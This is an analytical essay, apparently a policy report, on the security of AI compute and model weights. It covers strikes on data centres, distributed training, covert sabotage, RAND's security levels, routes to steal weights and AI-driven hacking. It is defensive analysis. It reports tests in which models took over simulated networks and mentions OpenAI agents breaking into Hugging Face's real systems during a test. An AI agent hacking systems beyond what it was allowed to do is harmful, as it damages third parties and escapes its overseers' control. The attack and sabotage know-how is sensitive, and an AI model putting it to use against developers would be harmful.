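Early in the war with Iran, the UAE's defence ministry said it had detected 541 Iranian drones and shot down 506, about 94 per cent. The other 35 fell inside the country. This was a good result for air defence, but Amazon still lost much of its computing capacity there.

Iranian-type one-way attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs several million. If a drone costs $35,000 and an interceptor $4 million, Iran's 541 drones cost about $19 million. Firing one Patriot interceptor for each of the 506 drones shot down would have cost about $2 billion, more than a hundred times as much. The UAE probably paid far less, because its air force also took part in the defence and cheaper weapons can bring down drones.

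By this measure the attacker has a large advantage, but a defender also compares the cost of an interceptor with the value of what it protects. EnterpriseAM puts the major AI building projects under way in the Gulf at more than $100 billion, so even $2 billion spent on defence would be about 2 per cent of their value. Air defence also protects airports, refineries and homes, so a rich state could well decide that guarding a few very large clusters is worth the money.

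The supply of air defences may be a tighter limit than their price. Ukraine was short of Patriot interceptors in October 2026, partly because the United States had used so many against Iran. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia had too little air defence to cover such a large country. A government that kept most of its AI chips at three sites could put its best defences around them, but it would have to take those defences from somewhere else. If it spread the chips over thirty sites, it would lose fewer in a strike on any one of them, but each site would be harder to defend.

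### Backups, dispersal and the forces behind a site

The cheapest protection is a copy of the data in another place. Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data after the strikes, and TechRadar found no reported losses among customers who had turned on Yandex's backup tools. Copies can also protect a training run, because developers regularly save the state of a half-trained model in files called checkpoints. If a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, the progress saved in it survives the destruction of the cluster.

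Spare capacity is harder to arrange. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but in four days it lost three of the five or six that news reports say it had. It still restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites in Russia, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*, a Vietnamese report. A large training run is harder to move than those services because it needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, and other projects are probably already using any suitable cluster.

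The UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country and using underground and blast-resistant structures. Ukraine has started moving digital infrastructure underground. These measures make an attack harder, but a buried data centre still needs power, cooling and network connections from outside.

The United States and China can also threaten to retaliate with conventional or nuclear forces, which Bahrain and the UAE could not do on a similar scale. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine from hitting its data centres, but Ukraine was already fighting for survival and had less to lose from a wider war. An American or Chinese government at peace would be starting a war by bombing a data centre on the other's soil, so the threat of retaliation should deter it much more. That threat probably protects sites in third countries less well. Amazon is an American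 company and Iran was already fighting the United States, but the Iranian drones fell on Gulf territory.

### Training across several sites

Dispersal would protect a developer better if a single training run could use many sites and continue when one failed. Standard training methods make this difficult because the chips exchange results at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this traffic.

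Suppose a developer has M groups of chips at different sites. Each group starts with the same model weights, θ_old, and trains its own copy for H steps on different data. Group m ends up with weights θ_m. The groups then pool their changes by computing an average:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

An optimiser, the rule that turns such differences into new weights, uses Δ to update the shared model, and every group continues training from the updated model. If H is 24, the sites synchronise once every 24 steps instead of after every step.

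In the original version every group had to wait for the slowest, so losing a site could still halt the run. Douillard and colleagues, at Google, removed this requirement by adding a central synchroniser that collects updates from the groups that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and leaves out any that have failed. A group that comes back copies the current model from another group and rejoins.

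They tested this by simulating a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight groups, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a standard system that could also drop failed chips. A model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) performed about as well with the new method as with the standard one under the same failures. It averaged 69.8 against 69.7 on text benchmarks and 58.6 against 59.4 on vision benchmarks.

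The experiments tested random, temporary failures and were not designed to show the effects of an attack. A missile would disable a whole site for months. The run could then continue, but only at the speed of the remaining groups, and the developer would need a second synchroniser in case it lost the first. The experiments also used thousands of real chips and simulated the rest, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

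Evidence that distributed training works for larger models is encouraging but incomplete. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports findings that distributed methods become more effective as models grow and in some settings outperform standard training. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that reducing communication has a drawback, because combining copies that have trained separately works less well. Developers also need power and buildings at every site. So distributed training probably reduces the damage a single strike can do, but it has not yet made large sites unnecessary.

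### How much time a strike buys

Three quantities determine most of the delay: the share of the developer's compute that the strike destroys (s), the number of months needed to replace it (m), and the number of months of training left at full speed (W). Assume that checkpoints survive and that the remaining chips can continue the run. The developer then works at a speed of 1 − s until the replacements arrive. If the run is still unfinished at that point, the delay is

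s × m

If the surviving chips can finish the run before the replacements arrive, the delay is

W × s ÷ (1 − s)

The actual delay is whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose Y keeps 70 per cent of its compute at one site, close to Yandex's share at Sasovo. X destroys the site halfway through a twelve-month training run, and Y needs a year to replace the chips. During that year, Y's surviving compute does what would have been 3.6 months' work at full speed. Y then needs 2.4 months at full speed to complete the run. It finishes 14.4 months after the strike instead of 6, a delay of 8.4 months.

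Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Y's situation | Delay |
|---|---|
| One site holds 70 per cent of compute; replacement takes a year | 8.4 months |
| The same, but the only checkpoints were at the destroyed site | 14.4 months |
| The same as the first row, but replacement takes six months | 4.2 months |
| The same as the first row, but Y makes up 40 of the lost 70 points with chips it had been using for other work | 2.6 months |
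| Ten equal sites, of which X destroys one | 0.7 months |

Keeping a copy of the checkpoints in another building saves Y six months, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips. Dispersal helps even more, because X would have to destroy seven of a rival's ten equal sites to cause the original delay. The last row depends on distributed training working at this scale without much loss of speed, which has not yet been shown.

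The calculation also leaves out Y's researchers. Unless the strike kills many of them, Y keeps what they learned from earlier models, and they can spend the delay looking for training methods that need less compute, although they need chips to test their ideas. Y might also replace the lost chips with newer ones. But Y may lose more time than the formula implies if X attacks again during the repairs, as happened to Amazon in Bahrain, or if Y cannot buy replacements.

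How much a delay of 8.4 months matters depends on the gap between the competitors. Reuters, in Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026), put Russia's AI developers up to nine months behind the leaders in the United States and China, and the delay could nearly erase a lead of that size. The delay would not permanently stop a rival that still had its staff, money and access to chips. If Y retaliated and delayed X's programme by the same amount, X would gain nothing on Y, and a third country might overtake them both.

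Once a training run has finished, Y can copy the weights to other data centres, and running a few copies of the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Destroying more of Y's compute could then limit how widely Y used the model, but could no longer prevent the model from existing.

### Overt strikes and covert sabotage

X could try to slow Y's programme secretly by tampering with equipment, recruiting an insider or using malware, as Stuxnet's makers did against Iran's uranium centrifuges. A covert operation would usually achieve less than a missile strike. If it disabled 10 per cent of Y's chips for two months, the formula gives a delay of about six days. A saboteur who quietly spoiled a training run could do more harm, because Y would have to go back to the last checkpoint it trusted, and would lose more work the longer it took to notice.

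Y may also find it hard to tell sabotage from routine failures. At the failure rate that Douillard and colleagues assumed, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have more than 3,000 failures on an ordinary day, and a few extra might not stand out. Systems that tolerate routine failures would also absorb some of the damage from small faults caused by a saboteur.

To delay Y for longer, X would have to repeat the operation, which raises the risk of exposure. If each operation delays Y by half a month and gives Y a 20 per cent chance of identifying X, a seven-month delay takes 14 operations. The chance that X remains unidentified after all 14 is about 4 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. Once Y has identified X, Y can retaliate and will probably tighten security at its other sites.

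An overt strike can cause most of its delay at once, but Y would quickly learn who was responsible. AWS first reported "objects" and identified them as drones a day later. Such strikes can also kill people. The regional governor said that Ukraine's attacks around the Kaluga strike injured nine, and the attack on Balakovo, where the Sberbank site stands, killed one person and damaged homes. X would therefore risk war for a delay of perhaps several months. Each act of sabotage would carry a smaller risk, but Y might make up the delay within days or weeks.

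## How easily can model weights be stolen?

Unlike an attack on a data centre, the theft of model weights leaves the owner's property intact, so the owner may not notice for months or years. Even if the owner finds out, it cannot take the copy back, because the thief can easily duplicate the file.

A thief also avoids the most expensive part of building a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the computing cost of using such a model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

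A state that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model might therefore still be able to use a stolen one. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) points out that thieves can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. But if the owner finishes a better model six months later, the thief has to break in again to get it.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

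Most discussion of weight theft now uses RAND's terms. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They divided attackers into five classes by ability and resources, and described a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encryption, multi-factor login, an ordinary cloud provider |
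| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, logs of all access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Few copies, no direct reading of the weights by staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Separate hardware for the weights, physical limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
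| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below it. Protection against insiders begins at SL3. At SL2 the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, whereas at SL3 even authorised staff must work through systems that make copying hard. Under RAND's benchmark, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make full copies. At SL4 the developer must build the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software.

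The developer must also test each independent layer as if all the others had already failed. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer. Its chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four about 0.8 per cent, and through eight less than 0.01 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator controls several layers, bribing that person could get an attacker through all of them.

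RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Routes to the weights

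RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over legitimate accounts, defeating the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a poorly protected extra copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, entering physically (up to a military takeover of the building), compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

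For each route and each class of attacker, the experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Eight routes were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A developer that plans only for criminals may not have considered these routes.

This variety helps the attacker, because strong protection in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a company spends heavily on network security but vets its cleaners badly, a spy service can get in through the cleaners. RAND also warned against judging an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch. States reuse their tools across many operations, so each further attempt is much cheaper than the first.

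### Limits on outgoing data

The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. If a model has N weights stored at b bits each, and a connection carries r bits a second, copying the model takes

t = N × b ÷ r

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, is a one-terabyte file. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A developer can therefore slow a thief by a factor of a thousand by limiting the connection's speed.

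The limit works best when it is built into hardware, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster. Even someone who has taken over every computer inside can't send data out faster than the cable allows, so the limit works whether or not anyone notices the intruder. The limit also gives the defender more time to detect the theft. If the security team has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the leak on any given day, a thief has about a 15 per cent chance of staying hidden for 93 days, but would almost certainly go unnoticed for 2.2 hours.

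A thief may not need the whole file. RAND noted that models work fairly well with their weights rounded to 4 bits. It also noted that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each word. The table shows how these shortcuts affect the time a theft would take. Its last column uses a limit of 5 per cent of a terabyte per year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second.

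| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5 per cent of a terabyte per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of them at 4 bits | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2.5 years |
| A model with 30 billion weights at 4 bits | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 33 hours | 110 days |

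A limit of 1 megabit per second looks strong in the first row but weak in the third. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its full size. If a developer applied the 5 per cent limit to a tenth of a terabyte, only 5 gigabytes could leave each year, and even the 125-gigabyte copy would take 25 years to steal.

At SL3, RAND suggests limiting the rate of output as one way to let researchers run their own code on the weights. In its example, a server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to extract. At SL4, the total output across all connections must stay below a set share of the weights, such as 5 per cent a year. SL5 also caps everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and paper, at 50 gigabytes a month. That cap alone would let a terabyte out in 20 months, so SL5 also relies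 on several people approving every transfer.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate users without stopping thieves.

### What the limits leave open

Much of that disagreement probably depends on what the model is for. At four bytes of text per token (a word or part of a word), 12.7 kilobits per second is about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve four customers at 100 tokens a second each. A research cluster could send out short summaries of its results under this limit, but a site answering millions of people could not operate.

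Copies that serve customers therefore need other protection. RAND's experts placed most hope in confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area and releases only the model's answers. In 2024 this was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was still incomplete. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks on the chip.

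Insiders can steal weights without going through the network. To open a new data centre, a developer has to move a complete copy of the weights there, and anyone authorised to do this can misuse that authority. Each additional site also gives a spy more people to try to recruit.

The limits also depend on models staying much larger than the answers people want from them. If a 15-gigabyte model became dangerous enough to protect, the developer would have to tighten the limits so far that little legitimate work could get through.

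They do almost nothing to protect research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief can learn some of the methods behind AI progress from a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A state that steals a method still has to train its own model, so this kind of theft mainly helps states that already have plenty of chips, while stolen weights are relatively more useful to states with few chips.

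### Progress towards SL5 since 2024

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Its participants include AI developers, chip providers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

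Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft standard in March 2026. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. In their design, the developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only computers in "weight enclaves" inside this network can reach the weights directly, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclaves. Staff outside the enclaves can still use the models and run experiments, including from approved remote offices.

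The draft mainly covers models that a developer uses for its own research, as it might if AI could do most of that research. This avoids having to serve millions of customers, but the standard would not protect any copies of a model's weights that the developer also kept for public use. Thiergart had asked in her talk whether a developer could keep offering a model to customers at SL5.

Each enclave must be in a single building. If two enclaves exchange more data than the limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, though they speculate that sites could exchange data daily on physical media. The distributed methods described earlier would help a training run survive a missile strike, but they depend on sending large updates between sites. A developer that follows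 the draft standard might therefore protect its weights by concentrating its compute in one place, where an attacker could more easily destroy it.

The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough to resist a state. Companies can check references and monitor sensitive work, but they lack a government's intelligence files and legal powers.

### Where developers stand

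Developers reveal little about how close they are to these levels. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. No laboratory had stated its level publicly, so this was her judgement. Laboratories may have improved their security since then, but the 2026 draft still treats SL5 as something for 2028 or later.

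Anthropic was more specific about which attackers it planned for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment, quotes Anthropic's policy at the time. Under ASL-3, a standard on its own scale, the company aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. This is roughly the range of attackers that SL3 covers. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard that could resist theft by states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

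The assessors gave Anthropic 10 per cent on setting measurable thresholds for this kind of protection, because the company had given only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to it. The score reflects how precisely Anthropic described its plans, not how hard its systems are to break into. Outsiders would need the results of attempted break-ins to judge that, and companies have good reasons to keep those results secret.

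### Known thefts

RAND counted one, or arguably two, leaks of leading models by 2024. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. The owners soon found out because both models became public, but a spy service would try to keep its copy secret.

Few thefts of weights have come to light since. Alexandra Alper of Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), contrasted this with the many cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic say Chinese companies used answers from the American companies' models to train their own. At the end of September 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights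 illegally. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

There are more public cases of stolen designs. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 chip design documents from the company. Google has a strong reputation for security but still failed to stop an insider. However, documents are much smaller than model weights, and more people need them for their work.

The lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence that the weights are safe from them. Such thefts could be rare because distillation and open-weight models give a rival cheaper ways to catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But thefts could also have gone undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they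 knew of had never become public.

### Who has the advantage

A developer that follows ordinary good security practice has a clear advantage over amateurs and opportunistic hackers. The security products it needs already exist, and many companies use them.

How well a developer can protect its weights from criminal groups and disloyal employees depends largely on whether it has actually reached SL3. If it has, outsiders would need several defences to fail at once. Insiders are more dangerous because they already have legitimate access and know where the copies are. The defender probably has a modest advantage at a well-run laboratory, but none at one that still lets researchers copy weights to their own machines.

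State hackers probably have the advantage even in their ordinary operations, because most laboratories were at or below SL3 when Thiergart made her estimate. They can also try repeatedly. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10 per cent chance of success, a state would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer at SL4 could reverse this advantage by making each attempt much less likely to work and fixing the weaknesses it exposed.

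The most capable states have a clear advantage when they make a theft their top priority, since nobody has shown that SL5 works. But such an operation could cost $1 billion, which is several times the cost of training a leading model in 2024, going by RAND's figures. A state would have little reason to spend that much just to save money on training, but it would do so to save time or to get a model it lacked the chips to train. If developers reach SL5, the advantage may shift towards them for models they keep in-house. Models they serve to the public from dozens of sites would be harder to protect.

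### What SL5 would cost

Security staff are the easiest cost to estimate. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 or more people. Assuming $500,000 per person, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. Shielded buildings, guards and custom hardware would cost more, and some of them take years to design and build.

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo was also one of the RAND researchers who concluded in 2024 that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. This help could include vetting staff and providing stronger encryption equipment than private companies can normally buy.

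Slower research may be a greater obstacle than the money. Even SL3 would rule out many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, because they give full access to the weights. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review, and common machine-learning software would probably fail the security checks. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity more than companies could accept. She adds that government clearances take too long, that many of the best engineers are not American citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

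Protecting research ideas as well would be an even greater burden, because researchers normally make progress by sharing them. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that developers may need isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

Whether SL5 is worth adopting depends partly on the developer's lead and on how likely a theft is. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival and SL5 would slow its research by 10 per cent. The developer would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, whereas a theft could eliminate the lead entirely. If the lead were all that mattered, SL5 would be worth adopting only if it reduced the annual chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If SL5 slowed research by 30 per cent, the reduction would have to exceed 60 points.

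These thresholds are too high from a government's point of view, because they leave out the harm a thief could do with the model. They also assume that the developer can choose SL5 when it needs it, but it has to order the buildings and hardware years in advance, before it knows how valuable its models will be or how hard other states will try to steal them.

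## Does AI itself favour the attacker?

A state can also use AI as a weapon, for example to break into networks, guide drones or develop pathogens. Most of the evidence on whether this favours the attacker comes from cyber operations, which also matter most for AI programmes because a state could use them to steal weights or sabotage a cluster.

### Skill, cost and the aim of the attack

Break-ins are so common that many policymakers assume the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, called this assumption "deeply misguided". She argued that analysts can assess the balance only for a specific operation between specific opponents, and that they should count what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. Her measure compares

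(benefit of attack − cost of attack) with (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

Skilled labour is most of the cost of both attack and defence. How much labour a task needs depends on how complex the aim is and how well the organisation manages complicated technology. Defence is usually more complex, because a large computer system has many flaws and the defender is unlikely to find them all before an attacker finds one. But the defender has full access to its own system, so it can scan continually and install updates promptly. Slayton attributed most failures of cyber defence to bad management.

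Attackers do best when their aims are simple, such as getting into a network. To damage machinery, they also have to understand the physical process that the computers control. Engineers often share this knowledge without writing it down, so an attacker may need human spies to get it.

Slayton tested her argument on Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran spent tens of millions on defence, which gave the defender a cost advantage of roughly 10 to 1. The attack set the Iranian programme back by less than three months. But both sides seemed to value the programme at about $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay was worth up to $2.5 billion, and the attack may still have justified its cost.

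These are rough estimates. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports that an investigation by the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion. Lohn notes that published estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million.

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, since it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was cheap to protect. He thought war games and public records of break-ins could provide better data. Slayton replied that Stuxnet deserved study because many states want to cause physical damage through cyberspace. She had also asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in takes, and learned that nobody recorded the number.

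Her distinction between simple and complex aims suggests that stealing weights should be easier than secretly sabotaging a cluster's cooling. AI that can do a hacker's work would make both easier. But a saboteur also needs to know how that particular cooling plant behaves, and AI would help less with this if nobody has written it down.

### What happens when both sides search harder

AI also lets attackers and defenders look for software flaws much more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled what happens when both increase their effort. The attacker wants zero-days, flaws that it knows about and the defender does not. Stuxnet used four in Windows.

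Suppose the defender's software has N flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw, so an attacker that spends A finds A of them, and a defender that spends D finds and fixes D. The expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. The results below assume ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

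| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

If AI doubles both sides' effort from 2 units to 4, the attacker gains, but if it doubles their effort again, to 8, the defender gains. The ratio R(D), which is the defender's effort divided by the effort an attacker needs to get one zero-day, also rises and then falls. Against a defender who puts in 1 unit, the attacker needs about 1.1, so R is 0.9. Against 5 units the attacker needs only 2, and R is 2.5. Against 9 units the attacker needs 10, and R is back to 0.9.

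*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in technology, attributes the pattern to two features of cyber security. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has not fixed, so the defender has to find them all. But a system that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so a thorough enough search will eventually find every one.

Real software changes, and if developers add new flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender may never reach the bottom of the table. The model also assumes the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used the same AI tool and it found the same five flaws for each, the attacker would have no zero-days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by each side might well overlap more with automated tools than with human experts, which would help the defender. They therefore considered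 the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence in the long run, provided that defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

The average number of zero-days can make the defender look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one. If each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws, the attacker has about a 98 per cent chance of having at least one zero-day. If each side finds nine, the chance is still 90 per cent. A defender with a single line of protection is therefore not much safer until it has found almost every flaw. Independent layers like those RAND recommends help much more. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of having a zero-day in each of eight layers would get through all of them only 43 per cent of the time.

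### Tests of AI hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability partly with "capture the flag" exercises, which test single skills. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts.

A real attack requires many steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

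In later tests, Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 out of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 out of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. This is relevant to sabotage because such systems run physical equipment, although Slayton's point about unwritten knowledge still applies to any real plant.

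AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over two years, the earlier rate would multiply the length by 8 and the later one by about 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

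The simulated attacks start with the attacker already inside the network, so they leave out the difficulty of getting in. On a real network, staff may also notice a failed attempt and respond. If staff never responded, a model that succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts would have about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Simulations are no longer the only evidence. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

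Sceptics argue that Anthropic exaggerated how dangerous Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about criminals, but much weaker evidence about states, which would normally try to hide a successful theft.

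AISI's simulations measure how well AI attacks, but not how well it repairs flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects results for both as of February 2026, before the Mythos tests. On one benchmark, the best agents produced a working demonstration of a flaw in a large software project in 28.9 per cent of cases. On another, they repaired 22.3 per cent of security flaws. The two benchmarks use different problems, so these figures do not show that attack is ahead. They suggest that AI was still unreliable at both in early 2026. This matters more to the defender, who cannot install a repair that breaks the system.

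### Which attackers and which defenders gain

Lohn collected nine common arguments that cyber operations favour the attacker and nine that they favour the defender, then asked how AI would affect each. Attackers can choose the target, the time and the goal, while defenders have to keep their systems running and deal with more bureaucracy. But defenders design the network, can watch what happens on it, and can recover after an attack. Lohn described 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, some helping attackers and others helping defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer.

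Some of his arguments seem to contradict each other. For instance, he argues that attackers need only one success, but also that they have to get past every defence. Both can be true, because an attacker may need only one of many companies to have weak security, and still have to defeat several layers of defence inside that company. But a spy who wants the weights of one particular model can't switch to an easier target.

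Zhuo and colleagues are concerned with criminals who want to make money from many victims. A shortage of skilled hackers has forced such criminals either to concentrate on a few valuable targets or to use crude automated attacks on many. Suppose a tailored attack by human experts costs $20,000 and a small firm's data is worth $5,000. The attack would lose money. If an AI agent can attempt the same attack for $10 and succeeds once in a hundred tries, each success costs $1,000 on average, and the small firm becomes worth attacking. States could benefit too, since a poorly protected supplier may give them a way into a better protected AI developer.

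Zhuo and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent this by training their models to refuse, because attackers can remove such training from open-weight models. They want defenders to build their own hacking agents and use them in controlled settings to find weaknesses before attackers do. Similarly, Slayton had argued that people need much the same skills for attack and defence, so a state can stay ready for offensive operations by working on defence.

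In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them monitor large networks and react to attacks immediately. He gave three reasons why this could change. The first is the cost of running the best models. Older automated tools were cheap, but the newest models work better when their users pay for more computation, as AISI's token results also suggest. If a thorough search costs $10,000 per system, a defender with 1,000 systems has to pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can search ten of them for $100,000.

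Withers also expected AI to carry out whole attacks without human help. Russia's cyberattacks had only a modest effect on its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. If AI could do that work in hours, an army could time cyberattacks to match events on the battlefield. Finally, mistakes matter less to an attacker who does not mind unintended damage. The NotPetya malware, which Russia aimed at Ukrainian businesses in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

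The cost argument depends on the price of running a model. If a given model becomes ten times cheaper to run, the defender's full search costs $1 million, a small expense for a leading AI developer. The attacker then keeps its advantage only if newer, more expensive models continue to find flaws that older ones missed. A government could also pay to search important systems, as it does for air defence.

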